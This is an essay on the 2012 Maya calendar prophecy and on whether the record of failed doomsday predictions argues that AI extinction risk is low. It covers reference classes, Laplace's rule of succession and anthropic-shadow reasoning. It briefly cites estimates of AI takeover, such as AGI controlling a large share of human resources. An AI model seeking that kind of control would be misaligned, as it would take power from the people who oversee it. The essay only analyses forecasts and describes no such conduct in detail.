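# The 2012 Maya apocalypse and failed doomsday predictions as an argument about AI risk

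## How a Maya calendar date became a doomsday prophecy, and how it failed

The 2012 phenomenon was the belief that the world would end, or that human consciousness would permanently change, on or around 21 December 2012. On that day, a cycle of about 5,125 years ended in the Long Count, a calendar that the Maya and other ancient Mesoamerican peoples used to count days from a fixed starting date. Some believers expected a collision with a hidden planet, a solar flare or a reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles, while others hoped for a spiritual awakening. None of this happened, and people who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity now cite 2012 as one of many failed prophecies.

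The prophecy was largely a product of the twentieth century. Maya scribes of the Classic period (roughly AD 250 to 900) carved the date at least twice, but no known Maya text predicts that the world will end that day.

### The arithmetic of the Long Count

Anthony Aveni, an astronomer and anthropologist at Colgate University, compared the Long Count with a car's odometer in the National Geographic Society's *Painted ancient Maya numbers reflect calendar reaching well beyond 2012* (2012). The usual notation has five places, and each unit contains 20 of the one below it, except the tun, which has 18 winals so that it stays close to the length of a year.

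| Unit | Made up of | Days | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| k'in | – | 1 | 1 day |
| winal | 20 k'in | 20 | 20 days |
| tun | 18 winals | 360 | 1 year |
| k'atun | 20 tuns | 7,200 | 20 years |
| b'ak'tun | 20 k'atuns | 144,000 | 394 years |

Scholars write a date with the largest unit first. For example, 9.11.16.8.18 means (9 × 144,000) + (11 × 7,200) + (16 × 360) + (8 × 20) + 18, or 1,381,138 days after the start, which falls in January of AD 669. The thirteenth b'ak'tun is complete on 13.0.0.0.0, which is 13 × 144,000 = 1,872,000 days, or about 5,125.37 years, after the start. The count starts on 11 August 3114 BC, and there is no year zero between BC and AD, so 13.0.0.0.0 falls on 21 December 2012.

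Scholars match Maya dates to European ones using colonial documents that use both systems, records of the Moon's phases, and radiocarbon dates from carved beams at the city of Tikal. A rival version places each date two days later, which is why some authors give 23 December.

The Maya count continues past 13 b'ak'tuns, so the day after its supposed end was 13.0.0.0.1. In *Bak'tuns and More Bak'tuns* (2012), David Stuart, an expert on Maya writing at the University of Texas at Austin, explains that inscriptions at the city of Palenque show the count running through 19 b'ak'tuns, after which the next higher unit, the piktun, turns over on 13 October 4772. People could take 13 b'ak'tuns for the end because the Maya also wrote the starting date in 3114 BC as 13.0.0.0.0. In Maya mythology that date closed a previous world and opened the present one, and the next b'ak'tun was numbered 1, so a second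 13 could seem to close this world in the same way.

### What Maya scribes wrote

Scholars know of two ancient inscriptions that mention the 2012 date. The longer passage is on Monument 6 from Tortuguero, in the Mexican state of Tabasco. The stone commemorates the seventh-century ruler Bahlam Ajaw and the dedication of a building in January 669. Near the end, the scribe adds 3.8.3.9.2, or 490,862 days, to the date of the dedication, which brings the day count to 1,872,000, the 2012 date. The verb *utoom*, "it will happen", follows, and then a few damaged glyphs that name an obscure god called Bolon Yokte'.

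Gronemeyer and MacLeod (2010), in *What Could Happen in 2012*, read the damaged glyphs as the subject of the verb. In their translation, the god Bolon Yokte' will go on display in a great "investiture", probably a ceremony in which someone dressed as the god would appear in procession. They call the passage "genuinely prophetic", though not a prophecy of planetary catastrophe.

In *What Will Not Happen in 2012* (2008), Stephen Houston denies that the passage contains any prophecy, retracting his 1996 suggestion with Stuart that the scribe foresaw a god descending in 2012. He now holds that the scribe jumps ahead to a round number in the calendar and then returns to the present, so the final glyphs describe the dedication of 669. Scribes at Naranjo and La Corona used the same device. Stuart accepted this reading and offered a modern parallel in *More on Tortuguero's Monument 6 and the Prophecy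 that Wasn't* (2011). Someone in 1950 who carved in stone that the New York Yankees won the World Series fifty years before the year 2000 will occur would not be making a forecast about baseball in 2000. Stuart also accepted part of the blame for the monument's fame, because New Age websites had seized on a quick translation he posted to a mailing list in 2006 under the label "Tortuguero Prophecy".

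Gronemeyer and MacLeod reasonably reply that the scribes at Naranjo and La Corona repeat the present date at the end, which makes the return to the present unmistakable, while Monument 6 has no such date. Stuart answers that other scribes also left it out. Because the stone is damaged, the question may never be settled, but it matters little to the doomsday claim, since the two readings are a costumed ceremony in 2012 and a building dedication in 669.

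Archaeologists found the second inscription in 2012 on a stairway at La Corona, in Guatemala. It mainly records a visit on 29 January 696 by Yuknoom Yich'aak K'ahk', king of Calakmul, who had lost a battle to the rival city of Tikal less than six months earlier. The king had celebrated the end of a thirteenth k'atun in 692, and the scribe calls him "13 k'atun lord". The scribe then looks ahead to the day when the next larger unit will also reach 13, a sacred number. Stuart reads this as a literary device that gives a defeated king some cosmic dignity. Marcello Canuto, who co-directed the excavation, said in UT Austin News' *Maya Scholar Deciphers Meaning of Newly Discovered Monument That Refers to 2012* (2012) that the Maya would have celebrated the date but made "no apocalyptic prophecies about it whatsoever".

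Other texts refer to dates well past 2012. In the Temple of the Inscriptions at Palenque, a scribe counted forward to 21 October 4772, an anniversary of the ruler K'inich Janaab Pakal's accession that falls eight days after the piktun turns over. A scribe who expected the world to end in 2012 would have had little reason to record that anniversary.

The painted room at Xultún, also in Guatemala, is weaker evidence than the headlines of 2012 suggested. *Ancient Maya Astronomical Tables from Xultun, Guatemala* (Saturno, Stuart and colleagues, 2012) reports four long numbers on its north wall. The largest, 17.0.1.3.0, equals 2,448,420 days, or about 6,703 years, which is just over 17 b'ak'tuns. But the numbers are intervals rather than calendar dates, perhaps for reconciling the cycles of Mars, Venus and the Moon. They show that scribes worked comfortably with spans longer than 13 b'ak'tuns,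 but not that anyone at Xultún had a particular distant future day in mind.

### How modern writers made the prophecy

Europeans attached end-times ideas to the Maya from the first meeting. Christopher Columbus was compiling a *Book of Prophecies* when he encountered Maya traders off Honduras in 1502, as John Hoopes, an anthropologist at the University of Kansas, recounts in *A Critical History of 2012 Mythology*. The scholarly version dates from 1906, when Ernst Förstemann interpreted the last pages of the Dresden Codex, a Maya book of astronomical tables, as depicting the world's destruction by flood. The archaeologist Sylvanus Morley repeated and embellished the idea in books of 1915 and 1946. Neither man connected the flood with the thirteenth b'ak'tun.

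Michael Coe linked the Maya calendar to the end of the world in his textbook *The Maya* (1966). The Aztecs believed that four earlier worlds had perished and that earthquakes would destroy the fifth, and Coe supposed that the Maya believed something similar. He saw hints that the Maya expected "Armageddon" to strike a corrupt humanity, and everything else that exists, on the last day of the thirteenth b'ak'tun. He mistakenly dated that day to 24 December 2011, which he corrected to 23 December 2012 in later editions. In *Seventies Dreams and 21st Century Realities*, Whitesides and Hoopes (2012) trace the 2012 prophecy to this passage and think that Coe chose the word "Armageddon" to play on Cold War fears.

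For nine years hardly anyone took notice. Then in 1975 a cluster of books and a television programme turned the date into popular culture:

- Alan Landsburg's programme *The Outer Space Connection*, with Rod Serling of *The Twilight Zone* as narrator, borrowed Coe's mistaken date and proposed that space travellers might return to Earth on Christmas Eve 2011.
- Frank Waters, a novelist, drew up an astrological chart for the same day in *Mexico Mystique*.
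- José Argüelles, an art historian, wrote of 2012 without naming a day in *The Transformative Vision*.
- Terence and Dennis McKenna reached 2012 in *The Invisible Landscape* by way of psychedelic mushrooms and the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination.

The books mainly predicted a change in consciousness rather than a catastrophe. Whitesides and Hoopes therefore distinguish a "poetic" branch of the prophecy, about spiritual transformation, from a "literal" one, about physical disaster. Both branches used the same date and often attracted the same readers.

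The date 21 December 2012 did not appear in print until 1983, in a table in Robert Sharer's revised edition of Morley's *The Ancient Maya*. New Age authors then adopted it. In 1987, Argüelles predicted that a beam of energy from the centre of the galaxy would arrive on that date. He also expected "galactic ambassadors" to arrive in 1992 or 1993, but none did.

Terence McKenna claimed that his formula, "timewave zero", charted the growth of novelty in the universe up to a final moment. He anchored it to the bombing of Hiroshima and got an end date in November 2012. When he learned that the b'ak'tun would end close to that date, he adjusted the theory to make the two dates match, and the 1993 edition of his book uses 21 December throughout.

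The story of Nibiru, an imaginary planet on course to hit Earth, has a similar history. It grew out of one person's claims to receive messages from aliens. Its proponents first predicted the collision for May 2003. When nothing happened that month, they dropped the date, and believers later moved the collision to December 2012, although the story had no Maya origin.

Explicit doomsday predictions about 2012 came late. Robert Bast wrote the first online articles about a possible catastrophe that year in 2001, and Hoopes judges that the idea became popular in 2007. Roland Emmerich's disaster film *2012* followed in November 2009. According to Savage Minds' *2012 the movie we love to hate* (2012), public interest remained higher after the film's release than before it, and rose steadily again during 2012. Kevin Whitesides told PBS that about 3,000 books had discussed the year since 1966. Scholars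 had written only four full-length treatments by February 2012.

Some promoters chose dates earlier than December 2012. *Anthropologist debunks doomsday myths* (2011) reports that Carl Johan Calleman, a pharmacologist and self-taught interpreter of the calendar, was among those expecting a worldwide unified consciousness on 28 October 2011. Many in the New Age movement then planned celebrations for 11 November.

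### Rebuttals, belief and the day itself

Specialists contradicted the prophecy well before the predicted date. Linda Schele and David Freidel, two leading Maya scholars, wrote in 1990 that the Maya did not regard 2012 as the end of creation. Houston retracted his claim four years before the predicted date.

Astronomers disputed the physical claims, and anyone with a telescope could check the main ones in advance. One popular theory held that the Sun would line up with the centre of the Milky Way at the December solstice. David Morrison, an astronomer at NASA, objected that the galaxy has no exact midline for the Sun to cross. The Sun is also so wide in the sky that its solstice position takes 36 years to pass over such a line, and even John Major Jenkins, the theory's chief advocate, put the closest alignment in 1998. The black hole at the galactic centre would have to be more than six million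 times closer to disturb the solar system. Nibiru, a planet supposedly about to hit the Earth, would already have been visible to the naked eye. Reversals of the Earth's magnetic field take at least a thousand years on most estimates.

The usual estimate that one in ten people believed the prophecy comes from Ipsos' *One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World* (2012), a poll for Reuters of 16,262 adults in 21 countries between 6 and 20 March 2012. Ipsos asked its online panel to agree or disagree that the Mayan calendar, which according to some people runs out in 2012, "marks the end of the world". Ten per cent agreed, but only 2% agreed strongly. Agreement ranged from 4% in Germany and Indonesia to 20% in China, and was 12% in the United States. Eight per cent agreed that they had felt anxiety or fear because the world was going to end in 2012.

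The statement is poorly worded, because a person could agree with it while meaning only that the Maya believed it, as Ewing (2012) pointed out in *We're all going to die, but is it statistically significant?* Ipsos had also given the same people a clearer statement, that they personally expected the world to end before 2012 was over, but left the result out of its release. When Ewing asked, the company said that agreement with this statement was three points lower, both globally and in Australia, and dismissed the gap as within the margin of error. That margin applies to a single country's sample of about a thousand. For all 16,262 people, it would be under one point. A better estimate of belief is therefore about 7%, most of it probably weakly held, and it is a little strange that slightly more people reported being afraid.

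Evidence of harm is patchy. Whitesides and Hoopes list a shooting in South Africa that hit police officers and two members of the Ramtha School of Enlightenment, whose founder claims to channel a 35,000-year-old warrior who foretold a cataclysm in 2012. The mayor of the French village of Bugarach asked for military support in December because so many believers had arrived, and a French organisation that monitors extremist groups feared mass suicides. All these reports predate the predicted day. The poll suggests that the most common harm was mild, ordinary worry among a great many people.

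On 21 December 2012 crowds gathered for festivities at Chichén Itzá in Mexico, at Tikal in Guatemala and elsewhere in the old Maya lands. The world did not end, and the Long Count continued past that date, reaching 13.0.13.17.15 on 4 October 2026.

On 23 July 2012, a massive solar storm that could have done serious damage missed the Earth by nine days. The near miss was a coincidence rather than a partial success for the prophecy, although believers had listed a giant solar flare among the possible causes of the end. The calendar gave no reason to expect a storm in July, and believers expected the flare to reverse the Earth's magnetic poles, which solar activity cannot do.

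### Why the episode comes up in arguments about AI

Campion (2011), in *The 2012 Mayan calendar prophecies in the context of the western millenarian tradition*, calls the 2012 prophecy the latest in a historic series of millenarian movements, which expect a sudden and total transformation of the world. Houston, in *2012: The Emperor of All Calamities*, likens it to the case of William Miller, the American preacher whose followers awaited the return of Christ in the 1840s. Critics extend the series to present-day warnings about AI extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans.

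Critics who bring up 2012 take what forecasters call the outside view of AI. They predict what will happen from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to predict how it will turn out, and set aside the details of the new case. Their reference class is prophecies of doom, and their base rate, the share that came true, is zero. The inside view instead predicts a case from its own details and causes. For example, suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, but eight of the builder's last ten kitchens ran late. A customer who takes the outside view plans for a delay because the base rate of late kitchens is 80%. The builder takes the inside view and expects to finish on time because the tiles have arrived and the plumber is free all month.

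## The argument from failed prophecies to low AI risk

The customer with the unreliable builder has ten earlier kitchens to go on. Critics who take the outside view of AI have the record of failed prophecies, and their argument has four steps:

1. Collect past predictions that the world, or humanity, was about to end. The 2012 prophecy is one of them.
2. Count how many came true. None did.
3. Put present-day warnings of AI extinction in the same class.
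4. Give the warnings the base rate of the class, and conclude that AI will almost certainly not kill everyone.

Hardly anyone disputes that past prophecies of human extinction have all failed, although nobody could have observed one come true. People disagree about whether warnings about AI belong in the same class as those prophecies and, if they do, how much evidence the past failures provide about AI risk.

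Critics make either a strong or a weak version of the argument. In the strong version, the base rate of failed prophecies settles the question, and nobody needs to look at any further argument about AI, however good. In the weak version, a person uses the base rate to set a low starting probability of extinction from AI, then adjusts it as the evidence requires. They still have to read technical arguments for AI risk, though with suspicion.

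### Critics who use the argument

An early statement of the strong version came from taw, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. The writer argued against belief in the Singularity, the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and transform the world, by placing it among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", a huge class with a "consistent 0% success rate". From this, taw concluded that superhuman AI is very improbable, and invited readers to find a class that would make it more likely, but doubted that they could.

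In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats the fear of AI as one more in a long line of mistaken panics, such as those over the famines forecast in the 1960s, overpopulation and peak oil. He regards it as settled that the warnings about AI are false and asks only why people make them.

Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, reaches a similar conclusion through religious history. Thelot starts from a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted end dates, most of them Jewish, Christian or Muslim, and fits religious prophecies and AI warnings to one template: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trial, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot concludes from this match that the AI warnings should concern policymakers less and are more interesting as an expression of ancient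 anxieties. The template is too loose to support that conclusion. Thelot's own illustrations include an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and an accurate asteroid warning would fit the template as well as a false one.

The argument was in the press again in the autumn of 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) took his examples of failed predictions from alarms about war and security. A British prime minister had warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and in 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Later alarmists, in Mueller's account, turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and were then "left with AI". Mueller also mocks the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity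 within a decade. He writes that if people are still here in ten years, the alarmists can say they were "90 percent right".

The joke has a point, because survival would barely count against such a forecast. A sceptic who puts the risk at zero gives survival a probability of 100%, and an alarmist who puts it at 10% gives survival a probability of 90%. Ten safe years would therefore favour the sceptic by a ratio of only 1 to 0.9, or about 1.1. But for the same reason, those years would not turn the 10% warning into a failed prophecy like Morgenthau's. Mueller's class mixes people who said disaster was certain with people who said it was unlikely but worth worrying about.

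*The Irish Times* has made this argument twice in its column on words. In April, Patsy McGarry's *In a Word ... Doom* (2026) argued that people would survive AI because they had survived radio, the car, the gramophone and television. In October, the newspaper's *AI apocalypse?* (2026) called "the end of the world is nigh" one of humanity's oldest catch cries. Most of McGarry's examples are not predictions of extinction. They come largely from a 1952 debate in which one panellist complained that radio had "reduced people to a moronic state" and another that people were better off when travel was slower. Only Seán MacBride, a former Irish minister for external affairs, mentioned the destruction of the human race, through a war that fast-moving news might help cause.

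Most critics cite failed doomsday predictions in general and seldom name 2012 or the Maya. Scott Gardner, who writes a humorous column for language teachers in Japan, is an exception. He compares AI doom with the millennium bug and mentions "the Mayan calendar fiasco of 2012" only in a parenthesis, where he jokes that it led him to sell some shares too early. Leaving out 2012 makes little difference to the argument, since it would be one entry among hundreds in a list as long as Thelot's.

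Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer on society and industry, defends the weak version in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He excludes religious prophecies, in which God transforms the world into a utopia, because he wants cases in which technology destroys it. His examples begin after the First World War, when politicians and novelists came to expect that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation, and continue through fears of nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming. He thinks people should still judge each prediction on its "technical merits".

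Landau-Taylor also offers a reason why old failures might bear on a new warning. Stories of technological doom have had a huge audience for a century, and in each case, he argues, writers went from claiming that a catastrophe was possible in principle to claiming that it was coming soon. If the same demand for such stories produces the warnings about AI, they would exist whether or not AI was dangerous, so their existence is poor evidence of danger. He takes this only as grounds for demanding a complete argument.

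These critics disagree about whether to count fears of nuclear war as false alarms. Mueller and Landau-Taylor do, while Lewis exempts nuclear war as the one technological threat that really was existential. That exemption is awkward for Lewis's case, because a prediction of nuclear war by a certain year can fail even though the missiles exist and could have killed hundreds of millions of people. A string of failed predictions therefore does not show that there was nothing to fear.

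### From a list of failures to a probability

An unbroken record of failure does not imply that the probability of success is zero. Someone who has drawn four white balls from a barrel cannot rule out drawing a black one next. The usual way to estimate the probability is the rule of succession, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under this rule, the probability that the next trial succeeds after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2), or 1/(n + 2) if every trial has failed.

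To derive it, suppose that at the outset every success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row at a given rate is (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting each rate by that chance and taking the average gives

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A "success" here is a prophecy that comes true. A critic who has collected 198 failed prophecies therefore gets 1/200, or 0.5%, for the next one. A critic who has collected four gets 1/6, or about 17%.

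So the probability depends heavily on who draws up the list. Thelot's list of more than 200 mostly religious failures gives a little under 0.5%. Landau-Taylor doesn't calculate a probability, but his main cases come to about eight: weapons between the wars, nuclear blast, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. Eight failures give 10%. If the three nuclear fears count as one and the four about industry as another, the same history contains only three failures and the probability rises to 20%. It is also early to count global warming as a failure, since the planet is still warming. How to count failures is unclear in long lists too. The Nibiru collision, which believers postponed to 2012, could count as two failed prophecies or as one with a new date.

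Applying the rule also means assuming that the new prophecy has the same fixed chance of coming true as the old ones. The formula provides no way to test this assumption. It gives the 199th prophecy a 0.5% chance whether the prophecy comes from a street preacher or from an astronomer with a photograph of an incoming comet.

Even the sceptic's own estimate is a problem for the strong version, because a 0.5% chance of losing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 40 million deaths. A critic would need 999,998 failed prophecies to bring the probability down to one in a million by this rule. People who felt sure that the world would survive 21 December 2012 were usually far more than 99.5% sure, and with good reason, but they could not have got that confidence from counting prophecies. They got it from knowing things about the case itself, such as that a planet about to hit the Earth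 would already be visible. The strong version tells people to ignore this kind of reasoning, which is called the inside view.

### Homework deadlines and reference class tennis

The longest-running dispute about the outside view of AI is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thinks that superhuman AI would by default exterminate humanity, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list post from October 2005, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no past situation is similar enough to support an outside view of when AI will arrive. He said the method needs data that are close to "independent and identically distributed", like repeated draws from the same barrel. He added that people who offer looser analogies tend to choose them after deciding what the answer ought to be. Hanson (2005) replied in the same thread that useful comparisons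 do not need such a close match. He proposed comparing AI with other cases in which someone predicted an event and said it was too different from everything else to compare.

Yudkowsky gave his full answer in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), partly as a reply to taw. He accepts the psychological experiments that gave the outside view its good reputation. In one, people who described in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the detailed planning had only made people more optimistic. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past,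 the students correctly answered that it was one day before the deadline.

A student in that position should ignore the plan and expect the new essay to go like the last one. In Yudkowsky's account, this is because there are many earlier essays, and the new one resembles them as closely as they resemble one another. The same habits affect each essay, even if nobody knows exactly what they are. None of this holds for the arrival of a self-improving AI. The essays show that students are bad at planning, but that doesn't mean people should stop listening to arguments about an event with no close precedent.

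When past cases differ this much from the new one, Yudkowsky expects what he calls reference class tennis, in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own conclusion. People had already proposed several for AI. Hanson grouped it with the great accelerations in growth, while taw grouped it with beliefs in a new world, none of which, taw said, had come true. Yudkowsky said that if forced to play, he would choose the origin of life and the time when human design joined evolution as a source of complex things. From these he would conclude that people who expect things to go on roughly as before end up looking foolish. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that AI was obviously like their own example. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept that this yields only "weak, vague predictions".

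Hanson's class is worth describing, because it shows how a sober outside view can lead away from taw's conclusion. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides human history into eras of steady growth with sudden jumps between them:

| Era | Time for population or output to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
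| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

Another jump of between 60-fold and 250-fold would cut the doubling time from 15 years to somewhere between three months and three weeks. (Hanson's article gives a month to a week, which is faster than these multiples imply.) Hanson thinks the most likely cause of such a jump is machines that can do most human mental work. The prediction is strange, but like taw's 0%, it comes from past frequencies. Taw counts beliefs about new worlds, whereas Hanson counts new worlds that came about, which few people had predicted. However, Hanson's reference class doesn't support warnings of extinction, and he expects that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people. The class also contains only two jumps, or four if one includes his more speculative ones about the growth of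 brains and of the universe.

Yudkowsky accused both men of using the outside view to shut down discussion. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to halt the debate and had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments. He objected that they relied on abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", without a good track record. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end the conversation, but maintained that he had done so in one 2008 post by telling readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next jump as an exception. Hanson also asks for "a wary open mind" in that post, so the charge seems unfair to him. It fits people who hold the strong version much better. Yudkowsky is right on the main point, that two or four jumps, each very different from the others, are not comparable to a drawer full of late essays.

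The term "outside view" causes some of the confusion. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of people who used the term had a reference class in mind. Many were using what he calls the anti-weirdness heuristic, the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction or "doomsday cult material" to be true. Kokotajlo thinks this feeling is sometimes useful, but that people wrongly give it the reputation of proper reference class forecasting. Most newspaper comparisons between AI and old prophecies are of this kind, listing a few memorable failures without explaining how they were chosen.

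### How far the estimate moves with the class

Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to do the job properly by collecting many reference classes and calculating a figure from each. The subject was superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across the board. Depending on how one selects and combines the classes, the probability that it causes human extinction by 2070 comes out anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The main classes for extinction over a fifty-year period look like this:

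| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out because a more capable species arose | 0 to 67% | 6.69% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% |
| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Someone who thinks of AI as a new and cleverer species would judge the risk by the fate of the large animals that vanished soon after humans arrived, while someone who thinks of it as one more thing that people say could kill everyone would get a figure close to zero. That last class is closest to the one the critics use, but Freitas-Groff filled it with dangers whose frequency scientists can estimate from physical or historical data, and left out prophecies like the 2012 one.

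None of the threatening inventions has caused human extinction, so the estimate for this class is calculated much like the rule of succession. Freitas-Groff used a slightly different starting assumption, which gives a probability of 1/(2n + 2) after n inventions without an extinction, roughly half of Laplace's figure. The formula gives the low estimate of 0.61% for 81 separate inventions, and the high estimate of 6.33% corresponds to about seven broad categories. Grouping the inventions therefore raises the estimate about tenfold, the same effect as with Landau-Taylor's cases.

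Freitas-Groff also calculated how dangerous the inventions could have been without making humanity's survival very surprising. If each of the 81 had carried a 5.5% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving them all. For the seven categories, the same 1% chance of survival allows a risk of nearly 49% each, so a short record without a disaster is weak evidence of safety.

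Freitas-Groff replies to Yudkowsky's complaint that reference classes should start a discussion, not settle it, which is the weak version of the argument. Disputes over which class to use do not trouble him much either, because some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of answers shows what range is reasonable, and people can see which comparison a very high or very low number depends on. This is a fair defence of using reference classes, but it adds little to the case that AI risk is low. Most of the classes do not support a probability of doom above one half, but several give a risk that a government would take seriously if it came from a power station. The same method also yields an estimate that AGI will control between 5% and 60% of the resources that humans now control, so on these figures a large loss of human control is much more likely than extinction.

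Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of forecasts of AI doom, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that for AI extinction "there is no reference class, as it is an event like no other". They add that the usefulness of a reference class is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Car insurers can choose different sets of past drivers and get estimates that differ by perhaps 20%, which is accurate enough for business. Political upheavals are harder to predict, and extinction by AI is much harder still. Asteroids are an exception among extinction risks, because astronomers can use records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur.

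Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and mass-casualty accidents as reference classes for AI risk. They argue that none of these helps anyone judge whether people can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. This may go too far, since animal extinctions are evidence about what happens when a more capable species competes with others for land and food. But they are right that such cases cannot supply a precise probability. They conclude that governments should not base policy on any of these probability estimates, and they direct this mainly at people who give high ones. Their objection applies equally to a low estimate drawn from failed prophecies, because the fact that Nibiru never arrived doesn't help anyone judge whether engineers could keep control of a superintelligent AI.

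## Selection effects in the record of failed predictions

No list of doomsday predictions can show that a prediction of human extinction came true, because nobody would be left to write the list. The record therefore shows a success rate of zero whether humanity was never in danger or has been lucky for a long time. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion in evidence that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. Some people who worry about AI conclude that the record of failed prophecies is worthless. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the blog Cold Button Issues, takes this furthest: "For all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job."

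### Surviving ten alarms

Suppose humanity has lived through ten alarms about its own extinction, and someone starts out thinking that two hypotheses are equally likely. On the first, none of the alarms carried any risk. On the second, each carried a 20% risk of killing everyone. The first hypothesis gives survival a probability of 1, and the second gives it 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. Survival is therefore about 9.3 times as probable on the first hypothesis as on the second, a figure that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. The probability of the second hypothesis becomes

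(0.5 × 0.107) ÷ (0.5 × 0.107 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.097,

so it falls from 50% to about 10%.

The other way to reason starts from the fact that a person must be alive to ask the question. Survival then has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of the second hypothesis stays at 50%. If that reasoning is right, surviving a thousand alarms would be no stronger evidence than surviving ten.

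### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), a paper mainly about natural disasters, makes the best-known scientific case for distrusting a record of survival. In its example, there is a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in a given period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of a thousand Earths in this position, five hundred have an eruption, and people survive on fifty of those. People are also alive on the five hundred Earths without an eruption, so only fifty of the 550 inhabited Earths, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times that share.

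If a disaster has probability P and humans survive it with probability Q, the share of surviving worlds with a disaster behind them is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). As Q approaches zero, so does this share, for any P below 1. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates, based on history, of the probability of an event that would certainly wipe them out. They call the unobservable part of possible history the anthropic shadow ("anthropic" means related to the existence of observers). For example, humans would not exist if a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit the Earth in the last million years, so the lack of a crater from one doesn't show that such asteroids are rare.

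Even if all this is correct, the bias affects only hazards whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. By studying nearby stars, astronomers can work out that a black hole is unlikely to hit the Earth, and no selection effect distorts that result. The paper lists AI among human-made risks, but adds that such risks are generally difficult to learn about from the statistics of deep history.

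### Why survival is evidence after all

The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would be foolish not to look for a further explanation. *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument* disputes the use of this story to explain why the universe is suited to life, but accepts that the prisoner should think it much more likely that the marksmen missed on purpose. A bystander should draw the same conclusion.

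In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) imagines two observers. Jack lives on Earth, where volcanic eruptions could have ended all life, and Jill lives on Mars, which has no such danger. Jill could have found Earth dead, so finding it alive gives her evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth's history that Jill knows. He knows only one thing more, that he is Jack, and this has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate as Jill.

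The figure of 5.5 is correct, but it describes what survivors will usually see when the chance of an eruption is 50%. Survivors need to work out the reverse, the chance of an eruption given what they see. Suppose there is a second thousand Earths, on which that chance is only 10%. A hundred have an eruption, and people survive on ten of those. A survivor finds one eruption in the record and doesn't know which thousand their Earth belongs to. There are fifty such Earths in the first group and ten in the second, so the odds are five to one in favour of the higher risk. If eruptions had been harmless, the numbers would have been 500 and 100, which gives the same odds, because the deaths remove the same share of Earths with eruptions from both groups.

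Thomas describes two effects that cancel. Survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but their long survival is a reason to think the rate is low. The same reasoning applies to disasters that nobody survives. A planet's long history without such a disaster suggests that one is improbable, just as a coin landing tails a thousand times in a row suggests that heads is improbable.

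Survival seems to be evidence about how large the risk was, though some people still think that survivors learn nothing. According to *No Anthropic Evidence*, a risk of death is detectable only if it changes the probability of something that a survivor observes. Toby Crisford tests this view with a game of Russian roulette in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). A player picks at random between two guns that look the same, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and must play again. If survival carried no information, keeping the gun or swapping it would make no difference. But players who always keep the gun survive both rounds about half the time. Only about one in 1,000 of those who always swap survives, because they must face the dangerous gun in one of the rounds. This seems decisive to me as a guide to action, whatever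 one thinks probability means.

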